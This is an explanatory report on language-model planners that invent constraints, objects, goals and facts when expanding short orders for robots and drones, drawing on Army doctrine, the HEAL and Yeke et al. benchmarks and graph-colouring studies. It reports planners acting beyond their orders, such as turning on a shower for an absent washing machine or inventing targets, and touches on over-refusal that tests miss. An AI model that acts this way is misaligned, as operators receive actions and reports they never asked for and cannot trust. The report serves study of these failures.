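# Constraints, objects, goals and facts that language models invent when they expand short orders

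## How a short order becomes a detailed plan

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Engineers increasingly use these models to direct household robots, drones and office software. A person types or speaks an instruction in ordinary language, and the model turns it into steps they can carry out. In this report, the instruction is the order, the person who gives it and is responsible for the result is the operator, and the system built on the language model is the planner.

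A short order like "Tidy the kitchen" leaves out many details a robot needs before it can move, such as which things belong where, which drawer has room, and whether the glass on the counter is somebody's drink. The planner usually fills these in well, which is why people use it. But it occasionally adds a time limit nobody set, an object that isn't in the room, a goal nobody asked for, or a fact nobody established, and the robot acts on the addition as if the operator had ordered it. Some researchers call this confabulation, the psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with something made up.

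People were expanding short orders long before machines did, and armies have written down in some detail how to do it.

### Why people leave things out

A sender omits what the receiver already knows. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command, says an order should never repeat standing procedures or anything the force commonly understands. Even units that come together in haste can work from a brief order, because soldiers share schooling, a professional vocabulary and a body of doctrine.

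The sender may also want to leave the method open. Army commanders write a commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and the situation they want at its end, so that subordinates can keep working towards that end when the plan fails. The U.S. Army advises that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The reasoning is that no commander ever knows enough to make every decision, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more, so orders should state the results to achieve and leave out how to achieve them.

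The doctrine's historical example is a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses S. Grant to William T. Sherman. Grant wanted all parts of the Union army to work together. Sherman was to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. Grant would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later. In a part of the reply that the doctrine doesn't quote, he said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Sherman had inferred this from Grant's purpose, and he put it in writing so that Grant could correct it.

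Trained people still get this wrong fairly often. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reviewed the evidence for the US Army Research Laboratory, with the aim of giving robots similar orders. One researcher had found that 97 intent statements ran from 21 to 484 words and often ignored the Army's guidance on what to include. In a field experiment by Shattuck (2000), battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent, and their company commanders wrote their own orders from these. Both then received reports that the situation had changed. In one report, the company could no longer carry out its mission as written but could still serve the larger purpose. In the other, it had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' responses matched their intent in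 17 of 32 cases, though 6 of those 17 were poor matches.

Thirty-two cases is a small number, and the judges were the people who had written the orders. Still, it is hard to dismiss the findings that officers who had worked together longer did no better and that some pairs disagreed about what a word like "delay" meant. Holder concludes that a statement of intent alone is not enough for people, and won't be enough for robots on most tasks.

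In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone argues that ordinary language developed among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, and was never adapted for instructing machines. It is ambiguous and depends on context. In an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, people who are told that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks will conclude that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks. Listeners supply this distinction themselves, since it isn't in the sentences. A programming language leaves no such gaps to fill, because each symbol has one meaning and the programmer must state everything the machine will need. Military language is somewhere between the two, with a standard vocabulary, fixed formats and readback, in which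 the receiver repeats the order before acting on it.

Freestone therefore advises against using language models for tasks that demand a high level of trust or autonomous decisions. Freestone explains well why orders have gaps, but says less about how often a planner fills a gap badly, which only measurement can settle. Freestone also discusses the 1960s ambition of letting people program computers in plain English, and says it failed for the same two reasons. Language models have since made something close to it routine by supplying the missing context themselves, so the operator no longer has to spell that context out and may never see it.

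### What a staff keeps apart

When a headquarters receives an order from above, its staff takes the order to pieces before planning anything. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers from December 2020, gives the procedure. (The guide takes several of its definitions from an older field manual, whose planning chapters the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced.)

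A specified task is one that the higher headquarters assigns outright. An implied task is one that the order does not state but that the unit must perform to accomplish a specified task or the mission. If the order is to hold the far bank of a river, crossing the river is an implied task. Staff officers derive implied tasks from the order, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian situation. The guide suggests marking every task on the list with an S or an I so that readers can tell which ones headquarters assigned.

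In Army usage, a constraint is a restriction that a higher command places on a unit, either requiring or forbidding an action. The guide also counts limits from the unit's own resources, such as the fuel it can carry, and from the ground, such as the number of vehicles that can cross a bridge in a given time. Each has an identifiable source. A staff may overlook a constraint or get one wrong, but no step in the procedure calls for inventing one.

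When the staff lacks a fact it needs to continue planning, it makes an assumption, which is something it accepts as true without proof. An assumption must be both likely and necessary. While it meets both conditions, leaders treat it as a fact, but the staff writes it down, keeps trying to confirm or refute it, and replaces it with a fact as soon as possible. The staff also prepares alternatives in case key assumptions prove false. In a U.S. Army example, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That assumption contains several others, about loading time, working ports, weather and enemy interference, and the commander has to know what they are. According to the Army's guide, an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong.

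The guide also tells the staff to seek clarification immediately if an order from above confuses them. Similarly, *3-21 Assumptions*, a US Marine Corps University training page, tells planners to forward their assumptions to higher headquarters where possible, so that the commander there understands the risk a subordinate is accepting.

### From order to execution

A planner built on a language model does the staff's work in a few seconds, usually without marking which tasks the order specified and which it only implied. The work has roughly four stages, though designers divide it differently.

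The planner first receives the order and the scene. The scene is everything the planner is told or senses about the present situation, such as a list of objects, a map, camera images or battery levels. Designers often add written rules that apply to every order. The planner must then connect the words of the order to things in the scene. If the map shows two gates on the north side, it has to pick one or ask.

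Next the planner writes a specification, a structured statement of the goals, restrictions and parameters. Freestone describes this step for software agents, which use a language model to translate a person's request into a machine-readable format. The format has slots that later software needs filled. Flight software cannot use "a sensible height", so the model writes a number. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text so far, and the label "time limit" is likely to be followed by a time limit. The model could also leave the slot blank or ask the operator, but only if the designers have allowed for that.

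The third stage turns the specification into a plan, a list of steps. The planner decides who does what, in which order, when to stop and what to do if a step fails. Few one-sentence orders mention any of this.

In the last stage, execution, the machine runs into situations the plan does not cover. Many systems then call the planner again with the current scene and its own earlier specification. Whatever the planner added at the second stage is now part of its input, where it looks exactly like something the operator said.

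People can fill the slots in a plan before a machine carries it out. Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent to follow when jamming cuts them off from their operators. In Corbett's fictional reconnaissance mission, the unit decides before launch which areas to search and which enemy systems to look for, in order of importance. A drone that loses its link flies to those areas in turn, compares its camera images with the list, works out grid coordinates for any matches, and flies back towards its operator until it can transmit. The drone may estimate positions or recognise objects badly, but people choose the areas and write the target list. Corbett would also like AI systems to turn a commander's written intent into machine-readable tasks of this kind, which he notes little research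 has tried in a military setting. If a language model did this, the model would write the target list instead of the unit.

### Two drones and a gate

Four definitions are enough to sort what a planner writes:

- An addition is anything in the specification or the plan that the order does not state.
- A warranted inference is an addition that the order, the scene or a standing rule supports.
- An invented addition is an addition that none of them supports.
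- A misreading is a wrong interpretation of something that is in the order or the scene.

Sherman's promise to keep Johnston busy was a warranted inference, since Grant had asked the armies to work together. The four main kinds of invented additions are objects, goals, facts and restrictions on what the plan may do. An invention differs from a misreading in that the order contains nothing that could have been misread, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

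A made-up example shows all of these. The operator of a fenced industrial site has two drones and gives the planner this order: "Check the north gate and report vehicles." The scene consists of a map with a single north gate on an access road, the drones' positions, and batteries that last 25 minutes in flight. One standing rule requires drones in the same area to keep at least ten metres apart in height. Suppose the operator gives the order on six days, and each time the specification contains a different one of these entries.

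| Entry in the specification | What supports it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| One drone flies at 30 metres, the other at 45 | The standing rule on separation | Warranted inference |
| "Vehicles" means the two drones, so report their position and battery level | The word is in the order, but the operator meant cars and lorries | Misreading |
| Finish within ten minutes | Nothing; the batteries last 25 | Invented restriction |
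| The second drone lands on the guardhouse roof to watch the road | Nothing; the map shows no guardhouse | Invented object |
| Follow any vehicle that leaves | Nothing; the order asks for a report | Invented goal |
| The gate closes at 18:00, so any later vehicle is an intruder | Nothing; neither the order nor the scene gives opening hours | Invented fact |

These inventions cause different problems. The guardhouse causes trouble quickly, because a drone cannot land on a roof that does not exist. The ten-minute limit causes no visible trouble. Both drones fly home on time, a lorry pulls up two minutes later, and the operator reads that there were no vehicles at the gate. The invented goal takes a drone away from the place it was supposed to watch. The invented closing time doesn't affect the flight, but the report wrongly lists a baker's van as an intruder.

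Whether an entry is a warranted inference or an invention depends on the planner's grounds for it, not on its wording. If the batteries lasted only twelve minutes, the ten-minute limit would be a careful, warranted inference. An entry without such grounds is an invention even if it turns out to be true. The gate might really close at 18:00, but the planner had no grounds for writing that, and on another site the same habit would produce a false alarm. Counting only harmful inventions therefore misses some.

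The Army's two conditions for an assumption are enough to classify most items in the table. The planner needs some height for each drone, because no drone can take off without one. It could have planned the flight without a time limit or a closing hour, so how likely those are doesn't matter.

The order is underspecified because it does not tell the drones how long to watch the gate, and the planner must settle that before it can act. A single look in passing would satisfy the order, and so would twenty minutes of hovering. If the planner writes "twenty minutes", the entry is necessary and plausible, but nothing supports twenty over five, so by the strict definition it is still an invented addition. A staff officer would also pick a figure, but would record it as an assumption and tell the commander.

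## Household robots that plan around objects that are not there

The guardhouse in the drone example was not on the map. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make similar errors when they plan housework. The researchers, at the University of California, Riverside, gave 12 models 2,574 prompts in which the order did not match the scene, such as an order that mentioned a washing machine in a home without one. The homes came from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and the tasks from an earlier test described in *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers examined only the goals that the models wrote, and no robot carried them out.

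### From an order and a list to a set of goals

The model receives an order, which can be as short as "Turn on washing machine," and a text list describing the scene. Each entry in the list gives an object, its current state and the states it can take. For example, a chair might be CLEAN now and able to become GRABBED or OCCUPIED. On a working robot, vision software would produce this list from camera images.

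The model answers with two kinds of goals. A node goal sets the state an object should end up in, such as the washing machine being ON. An edge goal sets a relation between two objects, such as soap inside the washing machine. Together they make a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and in what order. Li and colleagues use a small part of it, in which a formula looks like this:

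a₁ then … then aₖ then (p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₘ)

Each *a* is an action the robot must perform, each *p* is a condition that must hold at the end, and ∧ means "and". Most goals in the tests are conditions, but petting a cat needs an action, touching, because it doesn't change the cat's state in a way that a program could check.

Other software then searches for steps that satisfy the formula. It uses the formula, not the operator's sentence, so if the formula contains a washing machine, the robot has to find one.

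### What counts as an invention

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that has no basis in the input. Chakraborty and colleagues count one whenever the goals mention an object that is not on the list or a state that the list does not allow, regardless of what the order says.

CHAIR, one of the two reported rates, comes from research on image captions. It divides the number of invented items by the number of items the output mentions. Suppose the list contains clothes, soap, a basket and a shelf, and the model's goals are clothes in the washing machine, soap in the washing machine, and the washing machine ON. These goals mention three different objects, and the washing machine is not on the list, so the rate is 1/3, or 33%. If the goals also include the basket being on the shelf, they mention five objects and the rate falls to 1/5, or 20%, although the washing machine is still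 the only invented object.

POPE, the other rate, avoids this effect of length. The researchers know which objects they have made unavailable, so they ask a yes-or-no question about each ("Is a washing machine mentioned?") and report the share of yes answers. In the laundry example, the answer to the only question is yes, so the rate is 100% however many other goals the model writes. A CHAIR rate of 37.6% means that 37.6% of the objects in the goals are not in the home, not that 37.6% of plans contain an invented object.

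### Four ways to make order and scene disagree

For one set of prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, add up to three irrelevant household objects to the order without changing the task. The robot might be told to start the washing machine "while making sure the vacuum cleaner is not in the way" even though the home has no vacuum cleaner.

In the other three sets, the order stays the same but the list of objects changes. One set leaves out an object that the task needs. Another replaces names with synonyms, so that the washing machine becomes a washer and the soap becomes detergent. The third, called a scene–task contradiction, swaps the whole list for one from an unrelated scene, so the robot might have to do the laundry with a table, a cupboard and a plate. The table gives CHAIR rates for objects in VirtualHome, in per cent.

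| Model | Original tasks | Distractor added to order | Needed object deleted | Objects renamed | Full contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
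| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Larger models handle distractors better. The two smallest models in the table readily used the irrelevant objects, while GPT-4o mostly ignored them. Size helps much less against a full contradiction, where GPT-4o did about as badly as a model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results differed markedly from those of the other models.

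The renaming column measures a milder error than invention, because the renamed objects really were in the home. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its highest rate there, more than twice its rate under full contradiction. In one case the list included a pail, the order used the word "bucket", and the model used both words for the same object in a single set of goals. The plan still fails, because software that looks up "bucket" will find nothing, but the model has only failed to copy a name. Some of the distractor cases are also fairly harmless. Given "Place books on the shelf. Be sure not to bump into the printer", a model wrote the condition that the robot must not touch printer number 1. If there is no printer, the robot always meets that condition.

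Models were more likely to invent some deleted objects than others. When Chakraborty and colleagues deleted both the soap and the washing machine, models tended to write the washing machine back in and leave out the soap. The researchers attribute this to how often laundry and washing machines appear together in training text.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The rate under full contradiction was 36.0% with reasoning on and 18.4% with it off. The reasoning of two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggests why. One was given a five-step laundry order and a list of objects that did not include a washing machine. Its reasoning stated that the machine was missing, then concluded that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it", and the model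 put the machine in its goals. These are a handful of examples from small models, but in them the planner treated the operator's order as evidence about what was in the room.

Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, although under full contradiction four models, including Llama-3.3-70B at 45.0%, did worse there than in VirtualHome. The researchers attribute the lower rates to BEHAVIOR's orders, which spell out nearly every goal, such as which object to put under which table. VirtualHome includes orders like writing an email, which leave the model to work out that the robot must turn on a computer and hold a keyboard.

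Short orders can also lead a planner to produce an empty plan. In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 1,303 pairs of household orders, each with a full version, such as "heat up the bread with the microwave", and a shorter one with the same meaning, such as "heat the bread". Across six planners, the success rate fell by about a fifth with the shorter orders, and the rate of empty plans rose by about half.

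### Named in the order, or named nowhere

A plan can include a washing machine that isn't there because the operator mentioned one, or even when neither the order nor the scene contains one. Chakraborty's team mostly measured the first case. Distractors are in the order by design, and deleted objects usually are too, because many VirtualHome orders list their steps ("Find the basket of clothes. Put the soap and clothes into the washing machine"). The POPE questions cover only the objects that the researchers planted, deleted or renamed.

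In these cases the order mentions the washing machine, and the planner adds the unstated assumption that the machine is there. The operator has made a mistake and the planner goes along with it. People should expect such mistakes from each other now and then. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test of robot navigation, cites a 2002 experiment in which people got an object's location wrong in about one of every seven attempts to recall it.

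In some of the study's cases, the invention goes beyond the order. If the order is to write an email and the researchers have removed the computer, neither the order nor the list mentions a computer, so a planner that includes one has invented it. The published rates don't separate these cases from the rest. In another case, the order was to put "the books" into a carton, and the list had no books. The model wrote goals for exactly two numbered books, though neither the order nor the list indicated that there were two.

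The unaltered tasks better show how often models invent objects that appear nowhere. On these tasks, 11 of the 12 models had CHAIR rates below 6% in VirtualHome, while the small Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had a rate of 19.7%. No model reached 2% in BEHAVIOR. Li and colleagues had earlier asked models for whole sequences of actions on the same tasks and counted the sequences that named an object or action unknown to the simulator. In VirtualHome these made up 2.0% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 14.1% for Llama 3 70B. Some errors of this kind are clerical. In a case from *TaskGround* (2026), GPT-4o had to give the identification number of a dining area but wrote the placeholder "dining_area_id". The newer GPT-5 succeeded.

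Better models seldom invent objects when the order matches the scene, but they invent them far more often when the operator asks for something that isn't there.

Models invent states in the same way. Given an order that began "Arrange chairs", one model set the goal that the chair be ARRANGED, although the list allowed only CLEAN, FREE, GRABBED or OCCUPIED. Another set the state of a coffee filter to "INSIDE coffee_maker", which should have been a relation between two objects. Both states express what the operator meant, but software that accepts only listed states would reject them. For the stronger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B), invented states never exceeded 3% of the states mentioned, in either home and under any of the changes.

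### Turning on the shower

The planner received the order "Turn on washing machine." The list had a bathroom and a shower but no washing machine, and the planner set the goal of turning on the shower.

By the study's definition this is not a hallucination, because the shower exists and can be on, so the CHAIR rate is zero. It is still an invented addition, and arguably a worse one than a washing machine that is not there, because the robot will run water nobody asked for instead of failing and stopping. This case and others like it come from Claude and Gemini models, the two families with the lowest hallucination rates. One planner, ordered to pick up and stroke a cat, correctly noted that there was no cat, then said it would pick up clothes instead and set a goal of holding a pair of trousers. Another, ordered to wax the dust off a vehicle, set out to dust a bed and a door.

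Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the outputs without any hallucination correctly declined the task or gave an empty plan. Under full contradiction in VirtualHome, the share was 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. The remaining outputs set goals for objects that were in the room instead.

When the researchers deleted only one object, the models declined much less often, between 2.7% and 20.0% of the time. Those figures are harder to interpret because the researchers counted only an empty plan as correct. A person who is told to clear the table and finds one cup missing would clear the rest and mention the cup.

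### What feedback and pictures changed

The researchers also told three small models that they had made a mistake, either with general feedback that the answer was inconsistent with the scene or with specific feedback that named the objects the scene did not contain. With distractors, specific feedback nearly solved the problem, cutting Llama-3-8B's CHAIR rate from 25.6% to 2.3%. It helped less under full contradiction, where Llama's rate fell from 38.5% to 17.2% and Gemma-2-9B's from 52.6% to 38.2%.

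Adding a picture to the text helped a little. For the distractor prompts in VirtualHome, the team presented the scene to three small models that accept images, using a picture, text, or both. Gemma-3-12B mentioned the absent objects in 36.7% of the POPE questions with a picture alone, 33.0% with text alone and 24.1% with both. The other two models also did worst with a picture alone and best with both. The researchers did not try pictures with the other changes because that would have meant rebuilding the simulated rooms.

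Rates like these depend heavily on the set-up. *3D-VCD* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's word choices by comparing its predictions for the true scene with those for a distorted one. On HEAL's distractor prompts, the method cut Qwen-14B's rate of invented states from 16.5% to 5.0%, but its rate of invented objects only from 4.1% to 3.6%. Chakraborty's team had measured invented-object rates of 26.4% in VirtualHome and 15.8% in BEHAVIOR on the distractor prompts for a model of the same name, roughly six and four times the 4.1% that *3D-VCD* reports without the method.

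### Goals that nobody asked for

A planner can also set unnecessary goals for objects that do exist. Li and colleagues compared the goals that 18 models produced with reference goals for the unaltered tasks. For the VirtualHome task "Drink", GPT-4o's final goals included an open freezer and water inside a glass. Opening the freezer may be a sensible step, but taken literally, the goal requires the robot to leave it open at the end of the task.

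The researchers scored precision, the share of a model's goals that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference goals that the model found. In VirtualHome, GPT-4o had a precision of 26.4% and a recall of 59.1%, so almost three in four of the goals it wrote were not in the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher recall (69.6%) but a lower precision (21.7%). In BEHAVIOR, where the orders are more explicit, precision was 76.5% for GPT-4o and 81.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that the models, which had to output only final goals, included their intermediate reasoning in the answer.

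Some of the extra goals are real steps in the task that the test doesn't count as goals, rather than inventions. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) uses the same VirtualHome test and explains how it is scored. If the order is to wash dishes with the dishwasher, the correct goals are that the dishwasher is closed and on, with the plate, cup and soap inside. Opening the door is a step, so the test counts it as an error. On 68 of the tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.258 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.716 after further training on 274 other examples, which covered none of the same kinds of task. So few examples can't have taught it much about housework. More likely it learned how the test separates steps from goals, which suggests that many of the extra goals came from an unfamiliar convention. Reasoning alone helped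 less. On the full set of tasks, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.434 without such training, against 0.318 for its ordinary chat model.

The open freezer is weaker evidence of invention than the shower, because getting a drink from the freezer involves opening it. This difference may not matter to an operator who ends up with an open freezer.

### Models from 2026

The models in HEAL date from 2024 and early 2025. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested newer ones with photographs from five collections of robot and first-person images. Each photograph came with an order that the robot should not simply carry out, and in 1,250 of the 6,069 orders the reason was that the object was not there, as in "Give me the rubber duck" with no duck in view. This is again the case where the operator names the missing thing. The share of those orders that each model declined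 or questioned was:

| Model | Declined or questioned |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

GPT-5.4 went ahead with these orders nine times in ten. A Gemini model built for robots did worse than an older general-purpose one. Claude may have had an advantage, because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide which objects were absent from each photograph. Extra reasoning again made performance worse. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of these orders with reasoning off and 4.6% at the highest setting.

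The researchers then had GPT-5.4 Mini sort the cases in which GPT-5.4 had gone ahead when it shouldn't have. In 430 of them, the planner had made up a specific target, such as a red card beside a box, and described picking it up and handing it over. In 134 it had assumed a state it could not see, such as a door being open, and in 90 it had substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple for a real one. These counts cover every kind of order in the test, so they include both objects that the operator had named and objects that nobody had. In another 287 cases, the planner proposed to search for the object and then pick it up. These seem less clearly wrong, because a photograph shows only one view of a room and a missing note, for example, may be in a drawer.

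The default instructions told the models to respond as a robot attempting the task and did not mention declining. When the researchers added rules for when to decline, with examples, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate over a sample of 1,000 orders of all kinds rose from 15.4% to 88.6%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. But every order in the test was one the robot should decline or question, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the test could not detect needless refusals. In *VLN-NF*, a navigating robot that was simply given the option to report "not found" could give up too early.

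Chakraborty and colleagues and Yeke and colleagues examined only written plans. Some evidence of how robots move when an object is missing comes from systems in which a single model turns camera images and an order directly into movements. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that a robot had learned to pick up, and the arm still reached out and closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the order was a string of meaningless letters.

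## Restrictions invented in puzzles whose rules were fully stated

A household order leaves gaps, so it can be hard to tell whether a planner invented something or filled a gap that it had to fill. Logic puzzles remove most of that doubt because the text gives every object and rule, so any further rule comes from the model. Heyman and Zylberberg tested models on such puzzles in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (May 2025). The models sometimes added restrictions that were not in the puzzle and therefore declared solvable puzzles impossible.

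### How one extra edge makes a puzzle impossible

The puzzles were graph colouring problems. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The task is to give each vertex one of *k* colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each edge (u, v) therefore adds one restriction, colour(u) ≠ colour(v), and there are no others.

Suppose four people are going to a party, each in a red or a blue shirt, and nobody wants to match a friend. Alice is friends with Bob, Bob with Carol, Carol with Dave, and Dave with Alice. Alice and Carol can wear red, and Bob and Dave can wear blue. If Alice and Carol are also friends, then Alice, Bob and Carol all need different colours. There are only two colours, so the puzzle has no solution.

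Extra edges can rule out colourings but never allow new ones. A model that invents an edge but otherwise reasons correctly may therefore call a solvable puzzle impossible, but never the reverse. A model that overlooks an edge tends to make the opposite mistake and offer a colouring that breaks a rule. The type of wrong answer is thus a clue to what went wrong, even before anyone reads the reasoning.

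One added friendship can matter just as much in a larger puzzle. A sample prompt in the paper has eight people, 21 friendships and four shirt colours. Bob, Carol and Dave are all friends with one another, and Fran and Heather are each friends with all three. Fran and Heather therefore have to wear the same colour, which is allowed because they are not friends. If a model makes them friends, these five people need five different colours and the puzzle has no solution.

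### What the models got wrong

Heyman and Zylberberg tested six reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. They ran o3-mini and Grok at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of nine set-ups.

Each puzzle had two wordings. The "Math" wording described a graph with numbered vertices and listed its edges as pairs such as (0,3). The "Friends" wording described the same graph as friendships between people choosing shirts, with names in alphabetical order from Alice to Heather. In both, the model had to say whether a solution was possible and write "Impossible" if it was not.

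Each easy puzzle was to colour a graph with two colours. The set covered all 63 graphs with four vertices and at least one edge, and each set-up answered each puzzle five times in each wording. Only 18 of the 5,670 answers were wrong, and none of those errors involved calling a solvable puzzle impossible.

The harder set had 500 random graphs with eight vertices, four colours and between 14 and 23 of the 28 possible edges. Of these, 306 were solvable, so each set-up gave 1,530 answers to solvable puzzles in each wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of these wrong in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors in Math, and in 2,500 Friends answers each, o3-mini made two errors and Grok made five. In every set-up except Grok at high effort, most errors were claims that a solvable puzzle was impossible.

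A test on 711 solvable puzzles with 19 or 20 edges gave evidence against another explanation for this pattern, that the models search too few colourings before giving up. The same researchers had blamed poor search in an earlier paper. If poor search were the cause, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 should have done worst on the puzzles that are hardest to solve by colouring one vertex after another without going back, but they made fewer errors on those.

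### Invented edges in the reasoning

The researchers then wrote programs to scan the models' text for claims that an edge existed and compare those claims with the puzzle, and they checked the apparent inventions by hand. This method misses some inventions, so its counts are approximate minimums. Gemini and o3-mini did not show their reasoning, so the researchers used the explanations that came with their answers instead. The explanations from o1-mini, and from o3-mini at low and medium effort, had too little detail to use.

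For each false "impossible", they asked whether the answer would have been right if the invented edges had been real. The share varied widely. These are the extremes:

| Model and wording | False "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges were real |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Friends | 16 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Math | 39 | 33 |
| Grok 3 Mini at low effort, Math | 143 | 17 |

Invented edges can account for nearly all of the first two models' false "impossible" answers in these wordings, but for only 12% of Grok's. Some of Grok's other 126 errors may involve inventions that the programs missed, but it would be surprising if most did. Invention is a common way to fail at these puzzles, but how often it happens depends heavily on the model.

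Many answers were correct despite containing an invented edge. Sometimes the puzzle was impossible anyway, or a colouring still existed with the extra edge. In many cases, the model corrected the mistake later in its reasoning.

Models from different companies also tended to invent the same edges. In the Math wording, where the vertices are numbered 0 to 7, the edge that models invented most often was generally (6,7), followed by (5,6) and (5,7). In the Friends wording, it was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people alphabetically, followed by Fran and George, then Fran and Heather. The graphs were random, so every pair was about equally likely to be missing from a puzzle, and careless slips would have spread fairly evenly over the missing pairs. The repetition makes the error harder to catch, because asking the same model again, or asking a different one, may produce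 the same edge.

### Puzzles that punish one particular edge

A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer, and an explanation given after the answer may be an after-the-fact justification. The researchers therefore designed a test that used only the models' final answers.

They built two new sets of 400 solvable puzzles, again with eight vertices and four colours, and each set had 100 graphs for each number of edges from 20 to 23. The dense set used random graphs, each missing at least one edge that would make the puzzle impossible if added. In the adversarial set, (6,7) was always such an edge. If models act on invented edges, especially (6,7), they should do worse on the dense set than on the original puzzles, and worst on the adversarial set.

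Almost all of them did, in both wordings. Invented edges had explained few of the original errors for Claude and for Grok at low effort, but they explained a growing share of the errors on the dense and adversarial sets.

The difference in results between dense and adversarial puzzles is the best evidence that the invented edges cause the wrong answers. The puzzles match in size, number of edges and number of colours, and all are solvable, so a model that merely struggles with crowded graphs should do about equally badly on both. However, the adversarial puzzles may have fewer solutions, because if adding (6,7) makes a graph impossible to colour, vertices 6 and 7 must have the same colour in every solution. Renumbering the same graphs so that this edge became (0,1) would separate the two explanations. Even without that test, the invented edges seem to cause the errors, because the earlier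 test found fewer errors on puzzles that were harder to search, and the answers contained the predicted edges.

A last experiment tested only the two most accurate set-ups, o3-mini and Grok at high effort, on 500 puzzles with 12 vertices and six colours, half of them solvable. Both erred at most a few per cent of the time, though far more often than with eight vertices. Most errors were again false "impossible" answers, and most of those would have been right if the invented edges had been real, except for Grok in the Math wording (9 of 24). The edge invented most often was now (10,11), or Kathy and Larry in the Friends wording, so the habit evidently has to do with the end of the list rather than the numbers 6 and 7.

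Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a model released in 2026. The best models of early 2025 were already almost perfect on puzzles with eight vertices, so newer ones would probably fail only on larger puzzles. The rates are out of date, but the adversarial design would still work.

### Invented edges in other puzzles

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (October 2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues measured how often models invent connections in path-finding puzzles. The prompt lists one-way connections between numbered points and asks for a route from one point to another, which always exists. The researchers recorded how often a model's output contained at least one unlisted connection. The rate exceeded 50% in some conditions, but it was much lower for the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, than for the ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

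The researchers also read R1's reasoning on very large graphs. They looked at 20 cases where R1 wrongly answered that there was no route. It had overlooked a listed connection midway in 15 of these, missed one of the starting branches in five, and invented a connection in only two. In 20 other cases, where R1 gave a wrong route, it had invented a connection in 16.

These results are consistent with the colouring results because the two tasks use edges in opposite ways. In colouring, an edge forbids something, so an extra one leads to "impossible". In path-finding, an edge permits something, so an extra one produces a false route and a forgotten one leads to "no route". The invented edges appear in the wrong answers that they could have caused. However, the path-finding results weaken Heyman and Zylberberg's inference that models forget edges much less often than they invent them. They had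 not looked for forgotten edges and relied on indirect evidence from small puzzles. R1 regularly forgot edges when the list had hundreds of entries.

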